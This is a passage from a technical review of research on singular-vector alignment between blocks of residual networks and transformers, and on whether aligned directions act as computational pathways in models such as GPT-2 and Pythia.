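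The Jacobian of a whole transformer block also includes the effects of normalization and attention. Normalization makes the block almost insensitive to changes that only rescale h. The attention pattern for a given prompt determines how strongly each head's product W_O W_V contributes.

The Jacobian of a whole block maps the residual stream to itself. Its input and output directions use the same coordinates as those of every other block, so any two blocks can be compared, however far apart.

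### Testing whether two blocks share directions

The test first removes the skip connection, which carries the stream past the block unchanged. With it, the Jacobian would be I + J rather than J, and the identity can obscure the block's effect. In *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019), Rothauge and colleagues found that the singular values of such full Jacobians averaged about 1, apparently because of the structure of the blocks rather than training.

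The identity can also make the left and right singular vectors of I + J match. If J is small, both sets are close to the eigenvectors of J + J^T, whatever the block computes. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts found that in OLMo 3 7B before any training, the top 64 input and output directions of a middle block had an average overlap of 0.95 when the skip connection was included.

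The next step is to take the SVD of one block's Jacobian, J_j = U_j S_j V_j^T, and keep only the top K singular vectors on each side. Those vectors then serve as coordinates for the Jacobian of another block i:

A = U_j^T J_i V_j = (U_j^T U_i) S_i (V_i^T V_j)

If the two blocks have the same singular vectors in the same order, A is diagonal and contains the gains of block i. Large off-diagonal entries mean that block i mixes directions that block j keeps separate.

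The matrix A compares outputs with outputs and inputs with inputs, whereas the overlap matrix V_{k+1}^T U_k compares one layer's outputs with the next layer's inputs. A related matrix, B = V_j^T J_i U_j, swaps the input and output directions of block j. The table shows how the tests can disagree for two consecutive blocks, where block i is the earlier one. Each block has a single nonzero gain, equal to 1. The directions a, b and c are perpendicular, and "a → b" means that a block has input direction a and output direction b.

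| Earlier block | Later block | Overlap of earlier output with later input | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → a | a → a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a → b | a → b | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a → b | b → c | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Blocks amplify a direction repeatedly only if they all read from and write to it, as in the top row. If each of L blocks maps a direction to s times itself, the residual stream's component along that direction grows by a factor of (1 + s)^L.

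The blocks could also write the direction back with the opposite sign. The factor is then (1 − s)^L, and the component shrinks if s is below 1. A and B are the same in both cases, because the sign enters once through each block and cancels, so the sign has to be checked separately.

The alignment may not be positive. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiplied the output and input weights of residual blocks, leaving out the nonlinearity, and found that the traces of the products were mostly negative. The trace sums how strongly a product maps each coordinate direction back onto itself, so a negative trace means that the weights counteract their input on average. The few strongest directions may behave differently from the average.

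### Residual alignment in image classifiers

In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) applied both tests to residual networks that classify images. Most had 16 blocks, each with either two fully connected layers of width 512 or two convolutional layers. They trained the networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. A convolutional block's Jacobian could have 16,384 rows and columns, so they used a randomized algorithm to compute only its strongest directions.

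They found four properties, which they call residual alignment:

- The hidden vectors of a given image, taken after successive blocks, lie at equal distances along a straight line.
- The top left and right singular vectors of the Jacobians match each other, and they match across blocks.
- In fully connected networks, the rank of each Jacobian is at most the number of classes.
- The top gain is inversely proportional to depth, so block i has a top gain of about 1/i.

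The equal spacing follows from the other properties if the linear approximation is exact and there are two classes. Each Jacobian then has rank one, and block i multiplies the component along the shared direction by 1 + 1/i. The running products of the factors 2, 3/2, 4/3 and so on are 2, 3, 4 and so on, so the component grows by the same amount at every block.

Both A and B had visible diagonals, as expected if blocks read and write the same directions. Neither showed alignment between blocks before training. When Li and Papyan trained on only four, six or eight of the CIFAR-10 classes, fewer directions aligned, which suggests that the shared directions separate the classes.

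The paper describes residual alignment as a property of networks that generalize well, but the test accuracy of its networks ranged from 99.6% on MNIST to 30.4% for a fully connected network on CIFAR-100. Training also used strong weight decay, with coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, and the paper reports that weight decay strengthens the alignment.

To test the role of skip connections, Li and Papyan trained eight-block networks with and without them. (Training did not converge with 16 blocks and no skip connections.) Without skip connections, the top singular vectors of different blocks no longer matched.

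This experiment does not show that plain networks lack layer alignment. Without a residual stream, different layers have unrelated coordinates, so even a perfectly aligned deep linear network can fail this test.

Thakur and Khoury found a pattern in the weights that also depends on skip connections. After training, they could match each block's input matrix to its output matrix by the size of the trace of their product, relative to the product's norm. This method paired all the matrices correctly in a 24-layer residual network, but did no better than chance, at 3%, in a similar network without skip connections.

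Li and Papyan also tried stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training. Skipping each block with probability 0.3 strengthened the alignment. One possible reason is that any block's neighbors may be skipped, so the blocks learn to make similar, interchangeable changes.

### Why many blocks might share one direction

Li and Papyan explain the alignment with a simplified model. It treats the Jacobians as matrices that training can choose freely and minimizes

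loss(w^T (I + J_L) ⋯ (I + J_1) x, y) + (λ/2) (Σ_i ‖J_i‖² + ‖w‖²)

for one input x with label y, where w is the final classifier. They prove that this problem has a global minimum in which all the Jacobians have rank one, share their singular vectors and have equal gains.

The proof expands the product into a sum over all subsets of blocks. For fixed gains, every term is largest when the singular vectors of all the blocks match. Gains outside the shared direction then add to the penalty without improving the output, so they can be removed. Finally, spreading the remaining gain evenly over the blocks raises the output without raising the penalty.

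Suppose 16 blocks each amplify the same direction with a gain of 0.1. Together they multiply it by 1.1^16, or about 4.6, and their squared gains add up to 0.16. A single block would need a gain of about 3.6 to have the same effect, and the square of that gain is about 12.9. If each of the 16 blocks instead amplified a different perpendicular direction, each direction would grow by only 10%.

In a real network, the Jacobians cannot vary freely, and weight decay penalizes the weights rather than the Jacobians. The model also predicts equal gains, whereas the measured gains fall as 1/i. Li and Papyan attribute this difference to the choice of inputs, since the model describes inputs on the boundary between two classes and their main measurements use training images. When they evaluated trained networks on the boundary, the growth was exponential, as equal gains would produce.

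### Coupling in language models

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to more than 30 open language models, including Llama, Falcon, Gemma, Pythia and GPT-2. Because attention moves information between tokens, each block has a separate Jacobian for every pair of input and output tokens. To compare blocks, the researchers used the Jacobian that describes how a token's vector affects the block's output for that same token.

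In trained models, A had a visible diagonal for many pairs of blocks. In untrained models, it did so only when they compared a block with itself. Their coupling score summarizes the match:

c = 1 − ‖A − S_i‖_F / (sum of the top K gains of block i)

where S_i contains those K gains on its diagonal. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

Aubry and colleagues measured the score during the training of Pythia 6.9B and 12B, from step 128 to step 143,000, with K = 10. Its average over pairs of blocks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. In the 12B model, coupling also became stronger between adjacent blocks than between distant ones. This suggests that preferred directions change gradually from block to block. It does not show that each block uses the previous block's output, because A compares inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs.

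The hidden vectors also followed straighter paths after training. In *Transformer Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the work, Aubry and colleagues used a score that equals 1 for a straight path and increases as the path bends. The score averaged about 4.2 in trained models and 6.5 in untrained ones. Unlike in the image classifiers, the vectors grew roughly exponentially with depth, and the top gains followed no consistent pattern from block to block.

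### The correlation with performance

Across models, average coupling correlated strongly with scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on tests of knowledge and reasoning. In a linear fit, coupling accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.8). Coupling predicted performance better than parameter count, depth or width did.

The definition of the score complicates this result, because c is usually nonzero even when two blocks have no directions in common and A is therefore zero. With K equal gains, c is 1 − 1/√K, which is 0.68 for K = 10. For the correlation, Aubry and colleagues set K to a tenth of the model's width, or about 410 at a width of 4,096. Two unrelated blocks would then score 0.95 if their gains were equal, but close to 0 if one gain dominated. Some of the differences between models could therefore reflect how evenly the gains are distributed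 rather than how well the directions match.

The 2024 version instead used the total size of the off-diagonal entries of A, which gave an R² of 0.72 excluding models fine-tuned for code and instructions. This measure does not favor evenly distributed gains, but it depends on the overall size of the Jacobians. The two measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that the directions matter. Randomly rotating each block's singular vectors while keeping its gains would show how much of the correlation remains without matching directions.

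Even with a perfect measure, the correlation could have other explanations. Coupling grows during training, and models trained on more text usually perform better, so the amount of training could explain both. Pythia 12B, for example, trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and scored 38.8 on the leaderboard, while Llama 3 8B trained on 15 trillion and scored 62.4. Models from the same family also share data and training methods, so 30 models provide fewer than 30 independent comparisons.

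Aubry and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment when they trained three 24-layer vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different rates of stochastic depth. The results supported the link between coupling and generalization. But stochastic depth can improve generalization in other ways, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of coupling.

### Newer measurements of what blocks pass on

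Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether one block's top 64 output directions match the next block's top 64 input directions. Random directions would overlap by about 0.016 at a width of 4,096. With the skip connection removed, the overlap in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.019. A single perfectly matched direction among the 64 would raise the overlap to about 0.031, so most neighboring blocks in this model did not share even one.

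In OLMo 3 7B, the overlap started at chance and rose to 0.060 by the end of training, about what three perfectly matched directions would give. It reached 0.09 to 0.15 in blocks 6 to 14. Llama had no such peak, so the effect may depend on the architecture or the training recipe.

Within each Llama block, the overlap between input and output directions also stayed below about 0.20. Such low overlap is hard to reconcile with blocks that mostly map a direction back onto itself, but it is compatible with coupling in A, where blocks can share one set of input directions and a different set of output directions.

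The methods also differ in ways that could hide alignment. Fernando and Guitchounts averaged the Jacobians of 1,000 text samples before taking the SVD, so directions that are strong only on some inputs can cancel out. They also gave each block a single token at a time, whereas Aubry and colleagues used full prompts. With a single token, the attention weight is always 1, so the queries and keys have no effect.

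The effect of the averaging depends on how much a block's Jacobian changes between inputs. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B. Its score measures how well the strongest output directions match, weighted by gain, with 1 being a perfect match. For unrelated inputs, the score was about 0.8 in early and late layers but lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers. These Jacobians include the skip connection, so the scores do not describe the blocks' own contributions alone. Still, a direction that is strong for one prompt may be much weaker for another, especially in the middle layers.

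### Refinement or a sequence of steps

If every block reads and writes the same direction, the blocks can act as repeated corrections to one feature. The amount each block adds can depend on the current state of the stream, so the repetition may improve the answer. But once the Jacobians are fixed, the order of the blocks no longer matters, and one block with a larger gain could replace them all. For example, amplifying a direction by 10% and then by 20% gives the same result as doing so in reverse, or as amplifying it once by 32%.

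In a sequence of distinct steps, one block reads a and writes b, and the next reads b and writes c, as in the last row of the table. Reversing these blocks breaks the chain, because the block that reads b would run before b is written. But A is zero for this pair, so a high coupling score is better evidence of repeated refinement than of a sequence of distinct steps.

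## Whether aligned directions are computational pathways

An aligned direction is a computational pathway only if real inputs produce a signal along it and changing that signal changes the output as predicted. The best argument for treating aligned directions as pathways comes from linear networks, where we only need to check whether real inputs produce the signal.

### Exact routes in an aligned linear network

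Let σ_j^(k) be the gain of mode j in layer k. An aligned network with N layers computes

f(x) = Σ_j σ_j^(N) ⋯ σ_j^(1) (v_j^T x) u_j

where v_j is the j-th right singular vector of the first layer and u_j is the j-th left singular vector of the last. Each term is one mode, a separate route from input to output. Setting the mode's gain to zero in any one layer deletes that term and leaves the rest of the output unchanged, so it makes no difference where along the route the cut is made.

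Unaligned layers lack this property. Suppose two layers each have gains of 3 and 1, with a 45-degree rotation between them. Removing the first layer's top component leaves a network that responds only to that layer's weak input direction. Removing the second layer's top component leaves a network that responds only to a direction about 18 degrees from the first layer's strong one. Both remaining networks have a gain of 2.24, but they respond to very different inputs, so neither top component is a pathway through the whole network.

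### Rewriting the weights without changing the function

Alignment depends on how the weights are written. Let W_1 = W_2 = diag(3, 1), a diagonal matrix with gains 3 and 1. Now divide the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 3 and multiply its outgoing weights by 3, and do the reverse for the second unit:

W_1 = diag(1, 3) and W_2 = diag(9, 1/3)

The product is still diag(9, 1), and the function stays the same even with a ReLU between the layers. But the first layer now writes most strongly to the second unit, while the second layer reads most strongly from the first unit. The overlap of the top singular vectors drops from 1 to 0, although every signal still passes through the same unit and comes out at the same strength.

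In this example, each direction still has a match, but at a different rank. Rescaling can also break the matches. Suppose W_1 W_1^T and W_2^T W_2 both equal [5, 4; 4, 5], so the top direction in both layers is (1, 1). Doubling the first unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones puts the two top directions about 43 degrees apart.

Any two adjacent linear layers with no nonlinearity between them can be rewritten as an aligned pair with the same product, so unaligned layers can compute the same function as aligned ones.

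However, training favors some equivalent weights over others. The squared weights add up to about 91 in the rescaled pair and 20 in the original, so weight decay would push the rescaled pair toward the original. Researchers can also remove the ambiguity before measuring alignment. In a ReLU network, they can rescale each unit until its incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms, which gives a single version of the weights. In the diagonal example, that version is the original pair. Within an attention head, they can use the products W_O W_V and W_Q^T W_K, which do not depend on the head's internal basis. These steps make alignment well defined, but they don't show that the network uses it.

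### What a ReLU does to a matched direction

A nonlinearity can change a signal's direction. Suppose layer k writes to u = (1, −1)/√2 and layer k+1 reads from the same direction. A ReLU between them turns u into (1, 0)/√2, which is shorter and points 45 degrees away from u. It turns −u into (0, 1)/√2, so two opposite signals become perpendicular.

Part of the original signal survives. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, a signal of strength s along u comes out as

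(s/2) u + (|s|/2) (1, 1)/√2

The next layer therefore still receives half the signal along u. The other half lies along (1, 1) and depends on the size of s but not its sign.

This holds when the two units receive no other input. If other parts of the input add 1 to both, both units stay active and a signal of strength 1 passes in full. If they subtract 1 from both, neither unit is active and nothing passes. So with the same weights and a perfect match, all, half or none of the signal can pass, depending on the rest of the input.

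When a ReLU separates two layers, aligned weights show that a signal could pass along the aligned directions, but only measurements on real inputs can show when it does. This objection is weaker where no activation function separates the two matrices, as between W_V and W_O, or between a block that writes to the residual stream and one that reads from it. Most of the evidence about function therefore comes from attention heads.

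### Strong gain without an informative signal

A gain says how much a layer would amplify a direction if an input contained it. The average squared contribution of direction j to a layer's output is

σ_j² E[(v_j^T x)²]

where E denotes the average over real inputs. A direction with gain 10 on which inputs have a typical size of 0.01 contributes 0.01. A direction with gain 1 and a typical size of 1 contributes 100 times as much.

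A large contribution may carry little information about the input. If v_j^T x is close to 5 on every input and varies by only 0.1, the direction acts mostly as a constant offset. Removing it could badly damage the network, but that damage would not show that the direction distinguishes one input from another.

Head 9.6 of GPT-2 small (head 6 in layer 9) comes close to this case. It contributes to indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Anna and Paul went to the market, Paul handed an apple to" with the name that appears only once. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi found that the head's top singular direction mainly marks the first token of the text, whatever it is. The directions related to the task are weaker. The 7th separates names from actions, and the 28th responds to names.

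Ahmad and colleagues also trained a mask to select which singular directions of every attention and MLP matrix to keep for a given task. For IOI, it kept about 9% of them. The masked model's accuracy was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. Its output distribution was much closer to the full model's than when they kept the directions with the largest gains or a random selection.

For the value-output and MLP matrices, however, "removing" a direction meant feeding it activations from a slightly altered prompt, so the discarded directions could still supply everything the two prompts had in common. The result identifies the directions that distinguish the two prompts, and the model may need many more to produce a sensible sentence. The masks also treat each matrix separately, so they do not test whether the directions chosen in one layer match those chosen in another.

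High-gain directions can also carry informative input. In the classifiers that Garrod and Keating analyze, the strongest directions are the class means, which by definition differ between classes. Whether high gain reliably indicates that a network uses a direction depends on the network and the task.

### Removing the strong or the weak half

Yunis and colleagues suggest that networks may eventually be interpretable through their top-ranked directions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports a relevant pruning experiment on the same four networks whose alignment was weak. Yunis removed either the top or the bottom half of the singular values from every weight matrix except the last, without retraining. Networks that kept the top half performed almost as well as the full networks, and far better than those that kept the bottom half.

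Yunis points out that this outcome was not certain in advance, since pruning all the layers at once could have cut a weak but essential signal passing between them. The experiment is good evidence that the weaker half of the directions is mostly unnecessary for overall performance.

It is much weaker evidence for pathways, because the two halves are so unequal. In a large square matrix with independent random entries, the top half of the singular values accounts for about 89% of the total squared gain, and training concentrates the gains further. Removing the top half therefore removes most of the squared gain, regardless of which directions are in that half.

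Pruning can also succeed when layers are not aligned. In that case, the first layer's output spreads over all the second layer's input directions. If the second layer is random, removing the half of its directions with the smallest singular values would still preserve about 89% of the squared length of its output. The experiment tests how much gain matters within individual matrices, and half of a matrix contains hundreds of directions, far more than the top few where alignment tends to appear.

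The results for head 9.6 are compatible with this. Overall loss averages over every kind of text, so the directions that affect it most can differ from the few that matter for a particular task.

### More features than directions

The singular vectors of a matrix are perpendicular to each other, and there are never more of them than dimensions. A feature is a direction that represents some property of the input. A network may have more features than dimensions, in which case the features cannot all be perpendicular.

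Perfectly aligned singular directions can carry mixtures of features. Suppose one layer writes two features with equal strength along directions 60 degrees apart, and the next layer reads both equally. The two layers' singular vectors then align perfectly, but the top singular direction lies halfway between the features, 30 degrees from each, and the second lies along their difference. Removing the top direction would halve the length of both features and leave them pointing in opposite directions. With three equally strong features 120 degrees apart in a plane, the gains are equal in every direction, so the plane has no preferred singular vectors.

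In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) argue that attention heads can avoid much of this problem. They trained a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions and has one attention head. The head should attend when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another. The features formed ten pairs of opposites without the head. Adding it made the two relevant features perpendicular to all the others, and they matched the top left and right singular vectors of W_Q^T W_K.

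A theorem gives the singular vectors of the head's trained matrix. Let the columns of X be the features that can occur in query tokens, and let M = X X^T. If x_1 is the relevant query feature, the trained matrix has rank one, and its left singular vector is proportional to M^(−1) x_1. The same holds for the keys. Multiplying by M^(−1) shrinks components along directions that many features share. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, M is a multiple of the identity and the singular vector is proportional to x_1.

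The theorem partly assumes its conclusion, because the head learns to match a target head whose matrix already has this form. It shows only that training recovers the target. The toy model is better evidence that alignment arises on its own, since its targets depend only on which features are present.

Real features are also far from evenly spread. A second theorem allows small deviations, measured relative to an even spread. If queries and keys deviate equally, the theorem limits the angle between a feature and a singular vector only when the deviation is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the deviation in GPT-2 small using candidate features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into simpler parts. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 55, so the theorem does not apply to that model.

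In the toy model, alignment persisted under distortions close to the top of that range, with an average cosine above 0.75. This is encouraging, but the experiment stretched the features along only one direction, and real features may crowd together along many.

When the head needed more feature pairs than it had dimensions, the least important pairs shared the weakest singular direction, while most of the others each had their own. Sharing therefore affected weak directions most, at least in this model.

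### Sparse attention in GPT-2 and Pythia

In a real model nobody knows the true features in advance, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of their hypothesis. The score a head gives to a query token r and a key token s is a sum over singular directions:

r^T W_Q^T W_K s = Σ_k (r^T u_k) σ_k (v_k^T s)

If singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present, a few terms should account for most of the attention score. The test compares the attended token's score with the average score of the other tokens, because attention depends on differences between scores.

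In heads of Pythia-160M already known to matter for IOI, the sum became much sparser during training. This trend disappeared in a control that randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept all the gains, so concentrated gains cannot explain it. The largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values. That fits the earlier evidence that gain is a poor guide to what matters for a task, but it also means that important signals are often in the directions where the toy model suggests features are most likely to mix.

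They report that one to four directions were typically enough to reach the full attention difference in Pythia, and the counts for GPT-2 were also mostly small. These counts can understate how many directions matter, because a direction's term can be negative. If the terms are 3, 3, −2 and −2, the total is 2, so a single term exceeds it even though all four matter. Their main measure of sparsity avoids this problem by using absolute values.

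The study analyzes the query-key matrix of one head at a time. Its results make it more plausible that individual singular directions are units of computation, but it does not compare them with the directions that any earlier layer writes to.

### Channels between chosen heads

*Talking Heads* contains the closest existing test of whether aligned directions are computational pathways. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick started from pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to interact on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. An early head detects that a name is repeated, "inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 use this information, and a later "mover" head, 9.9, copies the other name to the output. The pairs are one to five layers apart, so the study does not measure alignment between adjacent layers in general.

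The composition score of each SVD component in an earlier head measures how strongly the later head reads that component. One component stood out in each inhibition head, and in head 8.6 it scored five standard deviations above the head's average. The duplicate-name head used two components. But no component stood out in another well-known pair, in which one head marks the previous token and a later head uses the mark in its keys. Heads can therefore interact without a clear match between single directions.

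The researchers then intervened and measured how much more the mover head attended to the correct name than to the repeated one. In the normal model, the difference was about 0.7.

- Deleting the best-matched component of one inhibition head generally reduced the difference by 7–14%, although it had little effect in head 7.3.
- Keeping only the best-matched component in each inhibition head left a difference of about 0.3.
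- Keeping only the component with the largest gain left 0.04.

In the last two results, the components with larger gains had far less effect than the matched components, so the match with the later head predicted function better than gain alone. Selection may account for part of the difference, since the matched components had also shown an effect when deleted.

Merullo and colleagues then replaced a head's output with a multiple of the matched singular vector. The sign and size of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first or the second name, regardless of which was correct. Random heads and components with other functions did not have this effect. The direction therefore represents a position, "first" or "second", rather than a particular name.

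Interventions of this kind can mislead. Suppose one direction varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers, while a second direction can affect them but never varies. Copying activity from one prompt to another along the diagonal between the two directions transfers some of the variation into the second. This changes the output, although the model never uses that route. Aleksandar Makelov and co-authors call this an interpretability illusion.

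Merullo and colleagues chose their directions from the weights rather than by searching for the largest effect, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. Swapping the signal along these directions between matched prompts removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name and changed the answer in 35% of cases. A direction that Makelov's group had optimized for the purpose removed 111.5% and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases, so the directions found from the weights came fairly close to the optimized one.

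They also used the channel to predict behavior on a different task. The model read a list of objects, then a second list with one missing, and had to name the missing object. Setting three inhibition components according to the correct object's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for lists of three. With this change, accuracy for lists of eight was about 51%, roughly the same as the unaltered model's accuracy for lists of four. The gain is good evidence that the directions carry position information outside the task where the researchers found them.

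In the same study, one component of head 8.3 matched the mover head strongly, but deleting it changed the attention difference on IOI by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, adding its direction to the residual stream had inconsistent effects. The component may serve some other purpose, but its weights alone did not show which inputs the model uses it for.

### Tracing signals on individual prompts

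Later methods identify the signals that matter on a particular prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the singular vectors of query-key matrices to trace attention in GPT-2 back to earlier heads. A small set of earlier heads was generally enough to explain each traced head's attention, and the connections generally affected performance on indirect object identification (IOI).

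Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, refined this approach in a method called ACC++. For a head that attends to a particular token, the method splits the residual stream into contributions from each earlier component, then splits each contribution along the head's singular directions. It removes the resulting contributions one by one, starting with those that raise attention most, until attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become the connections in a graph, and the method repeats the process for the heads that produced them.

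Most of these connections used a single singular direction. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the graphs averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 for the previous version of the method. The connections affect attention by construction, so their effect on the model's answer is a more independent test. Removing groups of them often changed IOI performance measurably, even though the residual stream vectors before and after removal had a cosine similarity of nearly 0.99. This small change makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation.

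The traces also show that a route can depend heavily on the input. In GPT-2 small, head 9.9 received markedly different signals depending on which name came first. Several heads marked the correct name as the second item of a pair when it came second, but head 9.9 relied on more general cues about sentence structure when it came first. Such descriptions come from a language model that was shown texts with strong signals, and only 63% of them in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B passed a statistical test against random texts.

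ACC++ shows that pathways do not require aligned singular vectors. It uses the singular directions of the head that reads the signal, and only part of the earlier component's output has to lie along one of them. A match between the two components' own singular vectors would make the connection stronger and easier to predict from the weights. ACC++ does not trace what caused an MLP to write its signal, so its graphs also have a gap at every MLP.

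The experiment with random labels also suggests that signals can pass between unaligned layers, since that network fit its training images without lasting alignment. Matched directions can go unused, as the component of head 8.3 did on IOI, so alignment is at best a way to find candidate pathways.

### A test that could decide a case

A convincing test would begin by predicting the effect of changing a signal from the weights alone. The researcher puts the weights into a standard form, picks a direction that one component writes and a later one reads, and calculates how much the reader's response should change. For example, if the writer's gain is 3, the reader's is 2 and the cosine between their directions is 0.9, one unit of input along the writer's direction should change the reader's response by 3 × 2 × 0.9 = 5.4.

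The next step is to check, on new inputs, that the signal varies and reaches the reader. Its variation matters more than its average size, because a constant signal carries no information about the input. If other components write much more strongly to the same direction, the chosen writer may have little influence over what the reader receives.

The intervention should replace the signal with its value on another real input. Setting the signal to zero can put the network in a state it never encounters, and it removes any constant offset along with the information, so the two effects can't be separated. In a residual stream, many components can read what one component writes, so the intervention also needs two versions. One changes the signal for every later component, and the other changes it only for the component predicted to read it.

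| Effect on the output of changing the signal everywhere | Effect of changing it only at the predicted reader | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large, as predicted | Nearly as large | The two components form a pathway |
| Large | Small | Other components read the signal |
| Small | Large | Effects through other components cancel it |
| Small | Small | The inputs do not use this route, or later components compensate |

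The control is a set of directions from the same writer that have equal gain and equally variable inputs but overlap little with the reader. With a cosine of 0.1, the predicted response is only 0.6. This weaker response follows from the weights, so observing it shows nothing new. The informative comparison is between the effects of each change on the network's final output. If the unaligned directions affect the output just as much, alignment has not helped to find the important computation.

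Repeating the test at several points in training would show how the causal effect changes as alignment develops. Pythia's public checkpoints make this possible for language models. In SwiGLU models, where alignment between MLPs appears early and later fades, the test could show whether the causal effect fades too. Lee's arithmetic networks are simpler to start with, because the top directions of their adjacent layers match almost perfectly and the networks are small enough to test every layer.
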